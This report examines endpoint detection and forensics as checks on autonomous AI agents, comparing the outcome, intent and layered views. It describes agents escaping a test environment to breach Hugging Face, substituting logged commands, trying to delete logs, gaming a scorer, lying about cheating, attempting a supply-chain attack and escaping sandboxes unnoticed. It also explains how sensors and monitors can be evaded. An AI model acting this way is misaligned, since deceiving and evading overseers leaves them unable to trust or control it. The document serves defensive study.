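# Endpoint Forensics as an Independent Check on Autonomous AI Agents

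## Endpoint detection and what makes it independent of an AI agent

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is security software that organisations install on their computers to catch intruders. An endpoint is any machine that runs software, such as a laptop, server, virtual machine or node in a computing cluster. EDR puts a sensor on each endpoint to record what happens there, and a central service analyses the records and can block a program or isolate the machine. EDR is now common. *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (Young, 2021) gave US federal agencies outside defence and intelligence 120 days to find the gaps in their EDR coverage.

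Companies now run AI agents on the same machines. These agents are AI models that act through tools such as a command shell or a browser. They can do some of the things an intruder does, such as leaving themselves a way back in, switching off a protection, or gathering data to send elsewhere. The question is whether EDR and the forensic practice around it can catch an agent doing these things without relying on what the agent says.

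Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a file conversion program. The agent correctly reports that the program is fixed and the tests pass. The machine's records also include an event that the agent's report does not mention, in which a process the agent started wrote a script into the folder whose contents Windows runs at every login.

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers*, an analysis of telemetry from the security company's customers, describes a case in which Cursor, a coding agent, used one script to write another into the Windows start-up folder. A detection rule blocked the write. The file's name referred to an application called EZConvert, which suggests a mundane purpose, but Sophos did not have the script's contents and could not confirm the intent. The account covers what happened on the machine but not what Cursor told its user.

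Such cases matter more as agents take on longer work. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes commercial coding agents that handle complex software engineering and system maintenance on their own, starting processes and changing files. An agent that a developer starts from a terminal usually runs as that developer and can open whatever the developer can. In the Sophos telemetry, one agent's processes read the browser's credential stores and listed the passwords that Windows had saved. The user had started that agent with its permission checks switched off.

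Many firms could not say where they are exposed to this risk. For *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams*, Alspach (2026) interviewed security executives after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Alspach acknowledges that such tests, some with safeguards deliberately reduced, differ greatly from normal business use. But Kristin Lowery of Optiv, which sells security services, said many organisations have no reliable inventory of where their agents operate, which identities they use or what data they can reach.

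### How EDR works

Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint, a representative product, runs a sensor on the device. According to Microsoft, the sensor continuously collects process information, network activity, logins, and changes to files and the registry (the Windows settings database). It sends this data, called telemetry, to a cloud service, which analyses the telemetry from all the organisation's devices together and compares it with threat indicators from millions of other devices.

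Much of the analysis consists of behaviour rules, which fire on what a process does, whatever file it came from. Traditional antivirus software mainly blocks known malware, so it would not help with the developer's laptop, where the script in the start-up folder is new and the shell that wrote it is a legitimate part of Windows. A rule against unexpected writes to the start-up folder can fire even though neither file is known malware.

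The telemetry also records process lineage, the chain of parent and child processes that links an action to the program that started it. On the laptop, the shell that wrote the script is a child of the coding agent's process, so an investigator can tell the agent's write from one the developer made by hand. Sophos used lineage in the same way to identify rule hits on processes descended from AI agents.

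When a rule fires, the product may block the action immediately, as it did with Cursor, or raise an alert. Sophos also has silent rules, which record a match but let the action proceed. Defender groups alerts that share a technique or a suspected attacker into an incident, so an analyst can study them together. The analyst opens the process tree, looks at what happened before and after, and decides whether to stop a process, isolate the machine or close the case. Microsoft says Defender can take some of these steps automatically, depending on how the customer has configured it. Analysts can also search the telemetry for activity that triggered no alert, a practice called hunting.

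Organisations often copy EDR records into a SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects logs from many systems and searches them for attacks. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Priority logs for SIEM/SOAR ingestion* puts EDR logs first in its suggested order and network device logs second. Its list of EDR events includes new scheduled tasks, Windows services and registry changes, which intruders often use to regain access later.

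Endpoint telemetry is an incomplete record of what happens on a machine. Microsoft states that Defender's detection is not intended to log every operation, and the sensor throttles high rates of identical events to avoid flooding the logs. The telemetry is therefore good evidence that the events it records happened, but much weaker evidence that nothing else did.

### Live detection and forensics

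EDR provides live detection, with alerts that arrive during the activity or shortly afterwards, when someone can still interrupt it. Forensics reconstructs events later from whatever remains. The *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, divides forensic work into four phases: collecting data in a way that preserves its integrity, examining it to extract what is relevant, analysing the results to answer the question that prompted the inquiry, and reporting the findings and the methods used.

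If no rule had fired on the developer's laptop, a forensic examiner could still have found the script in the start-up folder, read it, noted when it appeared and matched that time against the process records. The same telemetry serves both detection and forensics if someone keeps it long enough. Microsoft stores Defender telemetry for six months so that an analyst can go back to the start of an attack. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, similarly divides data by use. Some must stay immediately searchable for monitoring, some can move to cheaper storage if investigators can still retrieve it to reconstruct events, and some must be protected from change because it may serve as evidence. The federal baseline is to keep data searchable for six months and retrievable for a year.

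How much forensics can help a victim depends on what the intruder or agent did. A backdoor stays in a system, so a security team that finds it a week late can still remove it in time if no one has used it yet. But finding out a week late that data has left the company does not bring the data back. Agents make forensics harder because many work in temporary environments that the operator deletes when the task ends. The disk an examiner would want is then gone, and only the records that a sensor has already sent elsewhere survive.

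The NIST handbook also warns that people can alter electronic logs, and that an organisation should be ready to demonstrate the integrity of its own. When an AI agent is involved, the first step is to establish which program wrote the log.

### The harness, the transcript and the sandbox

A language model by itself only produces text. According to Zheng and colleagues, a developer turns it into an agent by adding a framework that executes tools and a control loop that manages prompts, tool calls and state. Together these form the harness. The model requests a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the model reads that output before making its next request. The transcript is the harness's record of this process, including the model's messages, reasoning and tool calls.

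Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the agent has finished. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. Endpoint telemetry extends this idea from the final state to the events along the way, including those nobody thought to test for.

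An accurate transcript can still omit the event that matters. If the model asks the harness to run a script, the transcript shows the request and the text the script printed, but it may not show which files the script wrote or which other programs it started. Zheng and colleagues criticize logging inside the agent's software for this reason, noting that a single shell command can evade it. They also criticize system monitors, which record that a shell wrote to a file but not why.

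Their own tool, AgentSight, observes both sides from outside the agent's code. It uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. One set of probes reads the agent's decrypted traffic with its model, and another records process starts, file openings and network connections. The tool then links the two by process lineage, timing and matching text. In one trial, the researchers told an agent to download and build a project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden command. The agent followed the command and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, from which a second language model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal. The trial was a single staged attack and did not measure how often the same setup would accuse an innocent agent,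 but it shows that the evidence could be collected without the agent's cooperation.

Operators often confine an agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what its commands can reach. A common form is the container, which has its own files and processes but shares the kernel of the host, the machine it runs on. The harness may sit outside the sandbox and send commands in, or it may run inside. Developer documentation from Cloudflare, a cloud company, lists both harnesses that use a Linux sandbox alongside the company's own runtime and command-line coding agents that run in a Linux sandbox. The harness's location matters for the transcript because an agent that shares a sandbox with its harness may be able to reach the harness's files.

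### Agent misbehaviour in the ATT&CK catalogue

Security staff already have a shared vocabulary for hostile acts on a computer in ATT&CK, which the American non-profit research organisation MITRE maintains. MITRE (2026) describes it as a public knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques "grounded in real-world observations". A tactic is the adversary's goal, and a technique is a way of reaching it. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates the current version, v20, to 13 October 2026 and lists 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company systems. This version also adds techniques that involve AI. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), a Japanese trade article, lists prompt injection (planting instructions in text that a model will read) and the removal of data through AI agents.

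The older parts of the catalogue cover most of what an agent might do to the machine it works on. For example, an agent might create a foothold, which is access that outlasts the session that created it, such as a start-up item, a new account or a stored credential. This falls under the Persistence tactic, which MITRE defines as trying to maintain a foothold.

An agent that disables protections, for example by stopping an EDR sensor, falls under Defense Impairment, MITRE's tactic for degrading security tools, including system logs. MITRE's April 2026 *Updates* introduced this name in ATT&CK v19, which split the older Defense Evasion tactic into Defense Impairment and Stealth. Stealth covers concealment, such as an agent disguising its work as routine activity. Makers of detection software label their rules by tactic, so the old name will stay in use for a while. Elastic's *Remap detection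 rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* tells customers how to find the rules that still carry it.

Staging means collecting, packing or placing data so that it can be moved out. It is a technique within the Collection tactic, described in MITRE's *Data Staged* (2017). Moving the data out without permission falls under a separate tactic, Exfiltration. MITRE notes that preventive controls cannot easily stop staging because it relies on ordinary system features, so defenders have to rely mainly on detection.

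MITRE defines each of these tactics by what the adversary "is trying to" do, but telemetry doesn't record intent. The Sophos rule that stopped Cursor belonged to its persistence group, yet Sophos could not say what the script was for. A human intruder's purpose is seldom in doubt, because the intruder was not allowed on the machine. A coding agent is allowed there, so the ATT&CK label on an alert is more a description of how the activity resembles an attack than a finding about the agent.

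### Four tests of independence

A record can check an agent's account of itself only if the agent neither wrote the record nor can rewrite it, and if somebody is in a position to use it. That gives four tests:

1. The record comes from the operating system or the network, and not from the agent or its harness.
2. The agent lacks the privilege to change the record or to stop the recording.
3. The credentials that administer the recording are different from any that the agent holds or can obtain.
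4. Someone other than the agent's operator, meaning the person or team that runs it, can see the record and act on it.

An agent's privileges determine what its processes may do on the machine where they run. They are separate from credentials for the console where an administrator configures the sensors on every machine. An agent with no rights over the local sensor could still defeat it if the developer's files held a key to that console. Cloud logs have the same weakness, and MITRE notes that an intruder with sufficient permissions can disable them.

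Whether someone besides the operator has access depends more on organisation than on technology. Young's memorandum required agencies to give CISA access to their EDR systems so that CISA could hunt for threats and coordinate the response. The memorandum did not concern AI agents, but it is an example of a body inspecting systems it does not run and acting on what it finds. The equivalent inside a company is a security team that can isolate a machine without asking the engineers whose agent is running on it. The company passes this test only weakly if both teams answer to an executive who wants the agent's work finished.

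Four common kinds of record fare as follows.

| Record | From the operating system or network? | Beyond the agent's power to change? | Separate credentials? | Can someone else act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness log | No | Only if the harness runs where the agent cannot reach it | Seldom | Only if the operator passes it on |
| Sensor inside the agent's container | Yes | No, if the agent has administrator rights there | Depends on who builds the container | Yes, for events already sent out |
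| Sensor on the host | Yes | Yes, while the agent stays confined and lacks administrator rights on the host | Usually | Yes, if a security team receives the alerts |
| Network log | Yes | Yes, if a separate device keeps it | Usually | Yes, if a security team receives it |

The harness log is the weakest of these records, but it is more than the agent's own account. Ordinary program code records the tool calls, so a model cannot falsify the entries merely by describing its work dishonestly. On a developer's laptop, however, the harness typically runs under the developer's account and stores its log among the developer's files, where an agent with a shell can edit it with the developer's permissions. Moving the harness to a separate server removes that problem, but the log still contains only what passed through the harness.

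A sensor inside the container gains some independence by taking its events from the operating system, but it runs in the same container as the agent it monitors. Operators often give an agent administrator rights there so that it can install software, and those rights may also let it stop the sensor. Events already sent to a central service are safe, so the record is most trustworthy up to the moment of interference. A sudden stop in events is worth an alert.

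A sensor on the host sits outside the container but can record what the container's processes do, because they share the host's kernel. Zheng and colleagues go further and describe "tamper-proof boundaries" at the kernel and the network. An agent cannot open a file without going through the kernel, so that boundary is hard to avoid. But AgentSight itself relies on a program running on the host, which anyone with enough privilege there can stop. The protection therefore depends on how well the agent is confined. It largely disappears when a developer with administrator rights runs the agent directly on a laptop with no sandbox, which is how many people use coding agents.

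A network log on a separate firewall or proxy is the hardest of the four for an agent to tamper with, since the agent would need access to another machine under other credentials. Some companies weaken this separation by managing their network through the same cloud account that their agents use. The larger drawback is that the log shows only which machine connected where and how much data passed, and encryption usually hides the rest. It could reveal a large upload to an unfamiliar server, but it would not show the script in the developer's start-up folder, because writing a file to a local disk sends nothing over the network.

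## Three views of what endpoint security can do about AI agents

Security companies, researchers and AI developers largely agree that a sensor outside an agent can record what the agent does to a machine. They disagree about how much that record helps to catch misbehaviour, and their views fall into three groups. The outcome view is that existing EDR rules are the right kind of defence because a harmful act leaves the same traces whoever commits it. The intent view is that EDR cannot assess an agent's act without information about the task behind it. The layered view is that endpoint sensors are one control among several, and that isolation and monitoring of the model's reasoning should act before them.

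The labels are shorthand, and the camps overlap. For example, the EDR vendor CrowdStrike argued for the outcome view in March 2026 and for something close to the intent view in July.

### The outcome view

Elia Zaitsev, CrowdStrike's chief technology officer, made the bluntest case for existing endpoint tools in TechSpective's *The Agentic Threat Surface Already Has A Defense* (2026). Zaitsev said that when a hijacked or mistaken agent decides to contact an untrusted server, what matters is whether the organisation allows the connection, not the decision itself. A model's reasoning is hard to inspect and varies from run to run, but to do damage the agent still has to open a file, start a program or make a connection, and software on the machine can detect and stop those acts. Zaitsev argued that endpoint detection and response (EDR) can already track behaviour by lineage and block it before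 it runs.

The argument has three premises:

1. An AI agent can harm an organisation only by acting on its machines, networks and accounts.
2. Those acts leave the same traces whether a person, a piece of malware or an AI agent causes them.
3. EDR already records those traces and can block many of the acts.

An organisation should therefore keep its existing rules enabled when it brings in agents, and apply them to trusted agents as well as unknown programs.

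Elastic, which also sells EDR, gave practical advice based on this in a late July 2026 post that matched its rules to public accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion. It advises against what it calls whole-tool trust, which means telling the EDR product to ignore everything a coding agent and its child processes do. An administrator might do this after tiring of alerts about the agent. On the developer's laptop, such an exemption would have allowed the script into the start-up folder without an alert.

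Elastic instead separates mechanics from outcomes. Mechanics are noisy steps, such as a build machine repeatedly installing the same packages, and an administrator can quieten the rules that detect them for particular processes and machines. Elastic lists four outcomes whose rules should stay on even when the parent process is an approved agent: a data-processing service starting a command shell or download tool, a process collecting credentials, someone using those credentials in an unusual way, and a new program or AI tool contacting an unusual destination. It gives the same advice about footholds and changes to an agent's configuration. Elastic prefers rules for single outcomes to rules for sequences of steps, because sequences are easier to evade and an agent can try many variations with little effort.

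Sophos reached a similar position from its customers' telemetry. It says its protections were "working exactly as designed" when they fired on coding agents, including cases where the agent was almost certainly harmless. A process that decrypts browser credentials exposes them whatever its reason, and Sophos says that having an AI agent perform such acts "does not make them safe". Sophos concedes that some rules will need tuning for agents known to be good. It treats the larger question of what an agent may do on a machine as a policy decision for each customer.

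The outcome view is most convincing for acts that almost no task could justify, such as an agent stopping the sensor that watches it. The view's third premise needs more care, because a vendor can show that it has a rule for a type of behaviour without showing that the rule would have fired. Elastic does not claim that its rules cover every variant the agents tried at Hugging Face, or that they would catch a harness built specifically to evade them.

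### The intent view

Harmless acts can leave the same traces as harmful ones, whoever commits them. Zenity's *Your Security Stack Was Built for a Different Attacker* says that a web request that sends stolen credentials to an attacker is identical, at the process level, to one that fetches documentation. It concludes that EDR monitors the action, but the threat lies in the intent behind it.

The example is weaker than it sounds, because EDR also records where a process connects, and a rule for unusual destinations might separate the two requests. Another of Zenity's cases is harder for EDR to catch, because the agent sends credentials out through a Slack integration that the company has authorised it to use, so the destination looks normal too. Identity records don't help much either, since they attribute everything the agent does to the developer.

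Zheng and colleagues call the underlying problem the semantic gap, the distance between an agent's intent, which begins as a plain-language request, and the low-level system events that follow. In their example, a developer asks an agent to restructure some code. The agent searches for documentation, reads a web page containing planted instructions, and inserts a backdoor. Neither a monitor inside the agent's software nor one on the system records anything that looks wrong. They argue that ordinary software is easier to judge because its source code shows in advance what it will do, whereas an agent generates its steps as it runs.

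In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to footholds. They argue that whether a write to the file listing a machine's scheduled tasks is benign or malicious depends on the request that prompted it. For example, the developer may have asked for a nightly backup.

Zenity argues that coding agents mostly run the same commands developers run all day, and that whether a command is acceptable depends on the task. Traditional EDR does not record the task, so it cannot separate acceptable uses from the rest. More rules of the same kind would not help, so Zenity says the gap is not a matter of configuration.

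Chris Corde, chief product officer of the EDR vendor SentinelOne, raises a different problem. He claims that traditional EDR products cannot detect agents that sit inside agent platforms (Alspach, 2026, *SentinelOne’s Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is ‘Flying Blind’*). His example is the downloadable Claude software, which runs a full virtual machine on the user's device. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a sensor on the laptop may record one busy program and little of what happens inside it. Where the activity is visible, Corde wants monitoring to catch "drift from intent", when an agent that a user has given one job starts doing something the user did not want. He thinks reading the prompt beforehand is not enough because agents behave differently every time.

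To catch drift, a monitor has to link each action to the request that led to it. Zheng and colleagues' tool, AgentSight, does this partly by looking for actions within about half a second of the model's reply. Bao and colleagues point out that a foothold defeats this method. If an agent creates a scheduled task and exits, the operating system's scheduler might run the task an hour later. The scheduler is not a child of the agent, so neither timing nor process lineage links the task to the agent.

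Their own tool, AgentLoupe, labels each request when the agent sends it to the model. The agent's child processes inherit the label, as do the files they write and any process that later opens or runs those files. In one staged trial, the researchers traced a scheduled task's network connection back to the exchange with the model that had produced the task's script. In another, an agent session left an instruction in a file that agents read, a later session obeyed it, and the file's label connected the two sessions. In EDR data, this would look like an edit to a text file, followed later by a command from an approved agent. Each result comes from a single demonstration, and the researchers have not measured how often the labels connect unrelated events or miss real connections.

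The scheduled-task trial also shows a limit of judging acts by intent. The attacker gave the agent its request and the agent carried it out, so there was no drift to find. The language model that reviewed the trace flagged it anyway, because a foothold that opens a remote-control connection is dangerous in itself. That reason is based on outcome, as in the outcome view, and it works here because the request was as bad as the act.

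Some proponents of the intent view sell products meant to solve the problem they describe. EconoTimes' *SentinelOne Opens AI Agent Detection Product to Early Access* (2026) reports that early access began on 21 October, eight days before the trade publication CRN ran the interview with Corde. Zenity sells software for securing agents. Elastic and Sophos have the opposite interest, since they benefit if customers decide that the EDR products they already own are enough. The academic papers are useful partly because they reach the intent view's diagnosis without an obvious connection to a product for sale. Zheng and colleagues, for example, released AgentSight as open source.

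### The layered view

OpenAI set out the layered view in an August 2026 technical report on how its own controls had failed to contain the models that broke into Hugging Face. Because capable agents can now discover unknown software flaws, find configuration mistakes at machine speed, and combine small weaknesses into a route through the defences, OpenAI concludes that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". It says organisations should also assume that agents may attack the controls themselves. If an organisation has several independent controls, agents have to get past all of them at once.

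Two monitoring programs under one administrator account would not count as independent, because an agent that obtains the account can switch both off.

OpenAI's plan begins with containment. High-risk or untrusted model code must run in virtual machines, with separate network limits for the sandbox and the cluster. Host-level sensors, which look for unusual workloads and attempts to gain higher privileges, are one of several detection measures. Others include deception-based tripwires and a common baseline of monitoring for identities, networks and the control plane (the interfaces that create and authorise machines and containers). OpenAI is also building tools to halt an evaluation quickly once someone decides to stop it.

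The plan gives more space to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system reads the reasoning a model writes as it works. OpenAI's monitors examine the available reasoning together with the model's tool actions, and look for behavior such as deception, data exfiltration or attempts to get around safeguards. Because a model may write about an action before taking it, these monitors can raise an alarm before an endpoint sensor has anything to record. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and pages them at any hour for the most severe alerts. If staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

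OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Because the company made that judgement after learning what had happened, the claim is better evidence that warning signs appeared early than that the monitor will detect a different plan.

A second early control is a mode of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in which another model reviews tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run, and blocks the risky ones or asks the user. In preliminary experiments on records from the incident, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

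Microsoft has taken a related position for ordinary companies. KIberblick's *Microsoft* (2026), a German trade article, reports that Hayete Gallot, the head of Microsoft Security, wants companies to regard agents as insiders. Gallot says the models are not malicious, but they are trained to reach goals, do not know the company's rules, and often have wider permissions than they should. If Gallot is right, companies need tighter permissions as well as better detection, because even close monitoring can be too late to stop an insider who has access to everything.

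### Where the views fit together

Zaitsev, Corde and Zenity disagree partly because they mean different things by "intent". Zaitsev means the agent's intention, which does no damage until the agent acts. Corde means the user's intention, which a monitor needs to tell whether the agent has strayed from it. Zenity means the reasoning and goals behind each of the agent's actions. A security team can agree with Zaitsev that an agent's intention is harmless by itself and still need the user's request to interpret what the agent did.

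The script that Cursor tried to write into the start-up folder shows how the approaches can work together. Sophos blocked it based on the act alone, which was reasonable given how intruders use that folder. An analyst who knew that the developer had asked for a program that opens at login could allow the script, but would have more reason for suspicion if the developer had asked only for a bug fix. An outcome rule can stop the act while an analyst checks the record of the task and decides whether to allow it.

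Most participants in this debate want a sensor on the endpoint, and none proposes to rely on the agent's own account alone. Zheng and colleagues collect their evidence at the kernel. Corde criticises products that watch only the network because they miss what an agent does to files, and says that only EDR vendors, or others with software permanently on the machine, can monitor agents adequately. Elastic considers endpoint data insufficient and also wants cloud and cluster audit logs, because an intruder who steals a credential from one machine may use it entirely through the control plane.

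CrowdStrike's *AIDR* (2026) combines the outcome and intent views in a sales pitch. It says that traditional tools "were not built for this moment", but also that CrowdStrike's telemetry already observed the relevant process behaviour. The planned product would link the agent's chain of prompts and tool calls to the operating system's process tree, so that an analyst could trace a prompt to the files it led the agent to read. CrowdStrike would use the sensor that Zaitsev said was already enough to collect the additional evidence that the intent view requires.

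### Five points of disagreement

The sharpest disagreement is over whether to trust the agent's records. Outcome rules work without them, while intent monitoring needs at least the user's request, and Zenity wants the agent's reasoning too. AgentSight and AgentLoupe reduce the risk of a doctored log by reading the traffic between the agent and its model from outside, but the reasoning they capture may still be misleading. OpenAI relies heavily on reasoning, and its investigation found that models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs used by its monitors, and the models were explicit about the deception in their reasoning. More capable models may not be as open.

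Coverage depends on where the agent runs. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) announced that runtime protection would extend to local agents on Windows. For agents built on Amazon's, Google's and Anthropic's platforms, it announced posture assessment, which examines their set-up and risks. Zenity objects that a posture check cannot catch an agent that passes and is then manipulated while running. Coverage can also fail on a machine that has a sensor. Elastic advises customers to use process lineage to quieten noisy rules. But Bao and colleagues show that a delayed foothold runs outside the agent's lineage, so an alert about it may not point back to the agent.

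Holders of the outcome view expect automation to handle the extra work created by false alarms. Zaitsev says a detection that was wrong half the time used to be too noisy to release, but becomes practical if software can sort the alerts at almost no cost. CrowdStrike reports that, on the machines it monitors, agents already set off 2.5 times as many leads for its threat hunters as humans do. Automated sorting helps with alerts, which someone can discard afterwards, but it helps less with rules that block, because a wrong block has already interrupted the developer's work. Holders of the intent view would reduce the errors by adding the task as context, but so far the published evidence for their tools consists mainly of demonstrations.

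An agent that disables the sensor is a problem for all three views, though only OpenAI's plan assumes from the start that agents will attack the controls. An outcome rule is useless once an agent has stopped the sensor that feeds it. Adding intent monitoring does not necessarily help. SentinelOne's product combines prompt monitoring with EDR on the same endpoint, so an agent with enough privilege there might disable both. The layered view is less vulnerable to this if some of its controls run on other machines under other credentials.

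The outcome view's main practical advantage is its low cost, since many organisations already pay for EDR and would mostly need to leave its rules on. Intent monitoring slows each task. Zheng and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 2.9% with AgentSight, and Bao and colleagues measured 4.5% to 8% with AgentLoupe, depending on the task. These figures exclude the cost of running the second model that reads the traces. OpenAI's version of the layered view needs the most infrastructure and staff, with separate virtual machines, two layers of network control, and night-time on-call staff with the authority to stop an experiment.

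## Whether the agent's own records can be trusted

Someone investigating why an agent wrote a script into a start-up folder would probably read the transcript first. The model writes the transcript's reasoning and final report, the harness records the tool calls, and each of these three parts can mislead in a different way.

### The final report, the reasoning and the tool-call record

The agent's final report deserves the least trust. On the developer's laptop, it described the repair accurately but left out the start-up script. Reports can also be false. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave five of them hacking exercises and looked for cheating. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the five would not admit to cheating when asked.

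An agent's chain of thought usually reveals more than its report, but it may not give the real reasons for an action. In July 2026, during an AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (one that reaches victims through software they rely on) against real people outside the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the scenario in simulation. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A monitor reading that reasoning would find an innocent explanation for the attack and no sign of concealment.

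The tool-call record is harder to falsify because the harness, not the model, writes it. This protection holds only while the machine runs the command shown in the log, and in July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents made the logged command differ from the one that ran.

### Altered tool calls in the Hugging Face incident

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym. In this test, an agent must attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. An estimated 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be attacked through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks shared notes on an improvised message board and soon worked out how to produce flags without attacking anything. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them.

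Two staff members of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that at least 20% of the agents in their dataset expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. The agents developed a way to make the transcript show one command while the machine ran another. Roughly 7% of the transcripts, at least 96 of them, contained such substitutions. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears with the output "SPOOFTEST". All the substitutions the investigators found were small, obvious tests of the technique.

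The technique was limited because an agent still saw only the output that appeared in its transcript, which also showed its preparations. A careful reader could therefore find where the recorded commands became unreliable, but could not tell from the transcript alone what had run instead.

Some agents also considered editing or deleting log files inside their containers to remove earlier entries that showed them obtaining a flag improperly. A few tried, but the authoritative record was stored elsewhere. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent successfully changed past entries, though they could not rule one out.

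OpenAI says that no observed attempt changed its monitors' logs or the logs its graders saw, and that the agents were mostly trying to fool automated graders. In every case the outside investigators saw, the agent's stated aim was likewise to trick the scorer, not a person. As far as they could tell, OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts at all, so the effort was unnecessary.

OpenAI's statement and the substitutions in 7% of the transcripts can both be true if OpenAI means that no agent changed an entry after the harness had written it. A substituted tool call leaves the log intact, but the output stored there is false. The distinction matters to an engineer securing the log store, but an investigator would be misled either way. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

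The investigators had unusually good access. They spent six days at OpenAI, spoke with nine of its researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the raw reasoning. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. But they could not question the main model or search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves.

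The investigators also relied on the kind of record whose integrity they were examining. Most of the transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because container resets had wiped it. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), so the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

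The 7% figure is closer to a minimum for this group, since subtle substitutions would be harder to find. It is not an estimate for agents in general, because these agents had used a message board where others were distributing the technique, and many had tasks they could not complete honestly.

A sensor on the host could have recorded the command that actually ran. But the agents had left their container to make the substitution work, so an investigator would first have to confirm that they had not also reached the sensor.

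### What only the reasoning can show

The main argument for reasoning monitors is that they can give early warning of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that models which "think" in human language give overseers a rare opportunity to look for an intent to misbehave. The paper concedes that this method misses some misbehaviour and may stop working as developers change how they build models. It recommends using the method alongside existing safety methods.

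The Hugging Face case supports them. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it could create a log with a "sanitized fake trajectory" for the scorer to find. The agents worked hard to disguise their actions but, according to Wijk and colleagues, did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. OpenAI's claim that its current reasoning monitors would have raised an alarm earlier depends on the agents leaving their reasoning undisguised.

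Wijk and colleagues also concluded from the reasoning that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Network and process records could show an agent downloading a private dataset, but the download would look the same with either motive. The motive affects the remedy because better protection for the answers would not have removed the agents' main reason for the attack, whereas removing impossible tasks from the test might have.

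An endpoint sensor also records little when the misconduct consists only of words. If an agent tells the developer that the tests passed when they failed, the sensor may show that the tests ran, but it does not record the claim. Deliberately poor work is even harder to detect, because the agent edits the same files and runs the same programs as it would if it were trying to do well.

### Evidence that monitoring is getting harder

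In December 2026 AISI published evidence that this opportunity is shrinking. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties it depends on while testing models before release, and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

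The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) cites AISI figures showing that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about six minutes. The result means that a model can do more thinking without leaving text for a monitor to read, although planning an intrusion is a different task from solving a competition problem.

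Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no data on how often models do this in normal use.

Models often suspect they are being tested. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a clean lab transcript is weaker evidence of what it will do on a company's servers.

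The 96% figure measures how often the thought occurred, whether or not it changed anything. Anthropic has a narrower measure, based on the model's internal activity, of cases where awareness of a test appears to shape a substantive choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts met that criterion, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Monitoring can also affect the record more directly. In OpenAI's tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

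In another AISI experiment, a monitor that checked models' actions but not their reasoning still missed some of their escapes from simulated sandboxes. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex operations.

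This experiment also gives reason for caution about the outcome view, because its monitor judged actions without seeing the agent's reasoning. But it doesn't measure how well EDR would perform. Taylor and colleagues describe an agent's actions as its tool calls and their outputs, which are what the harness records. EDR would also record the events that followed each call, and would use different rules to judge them.

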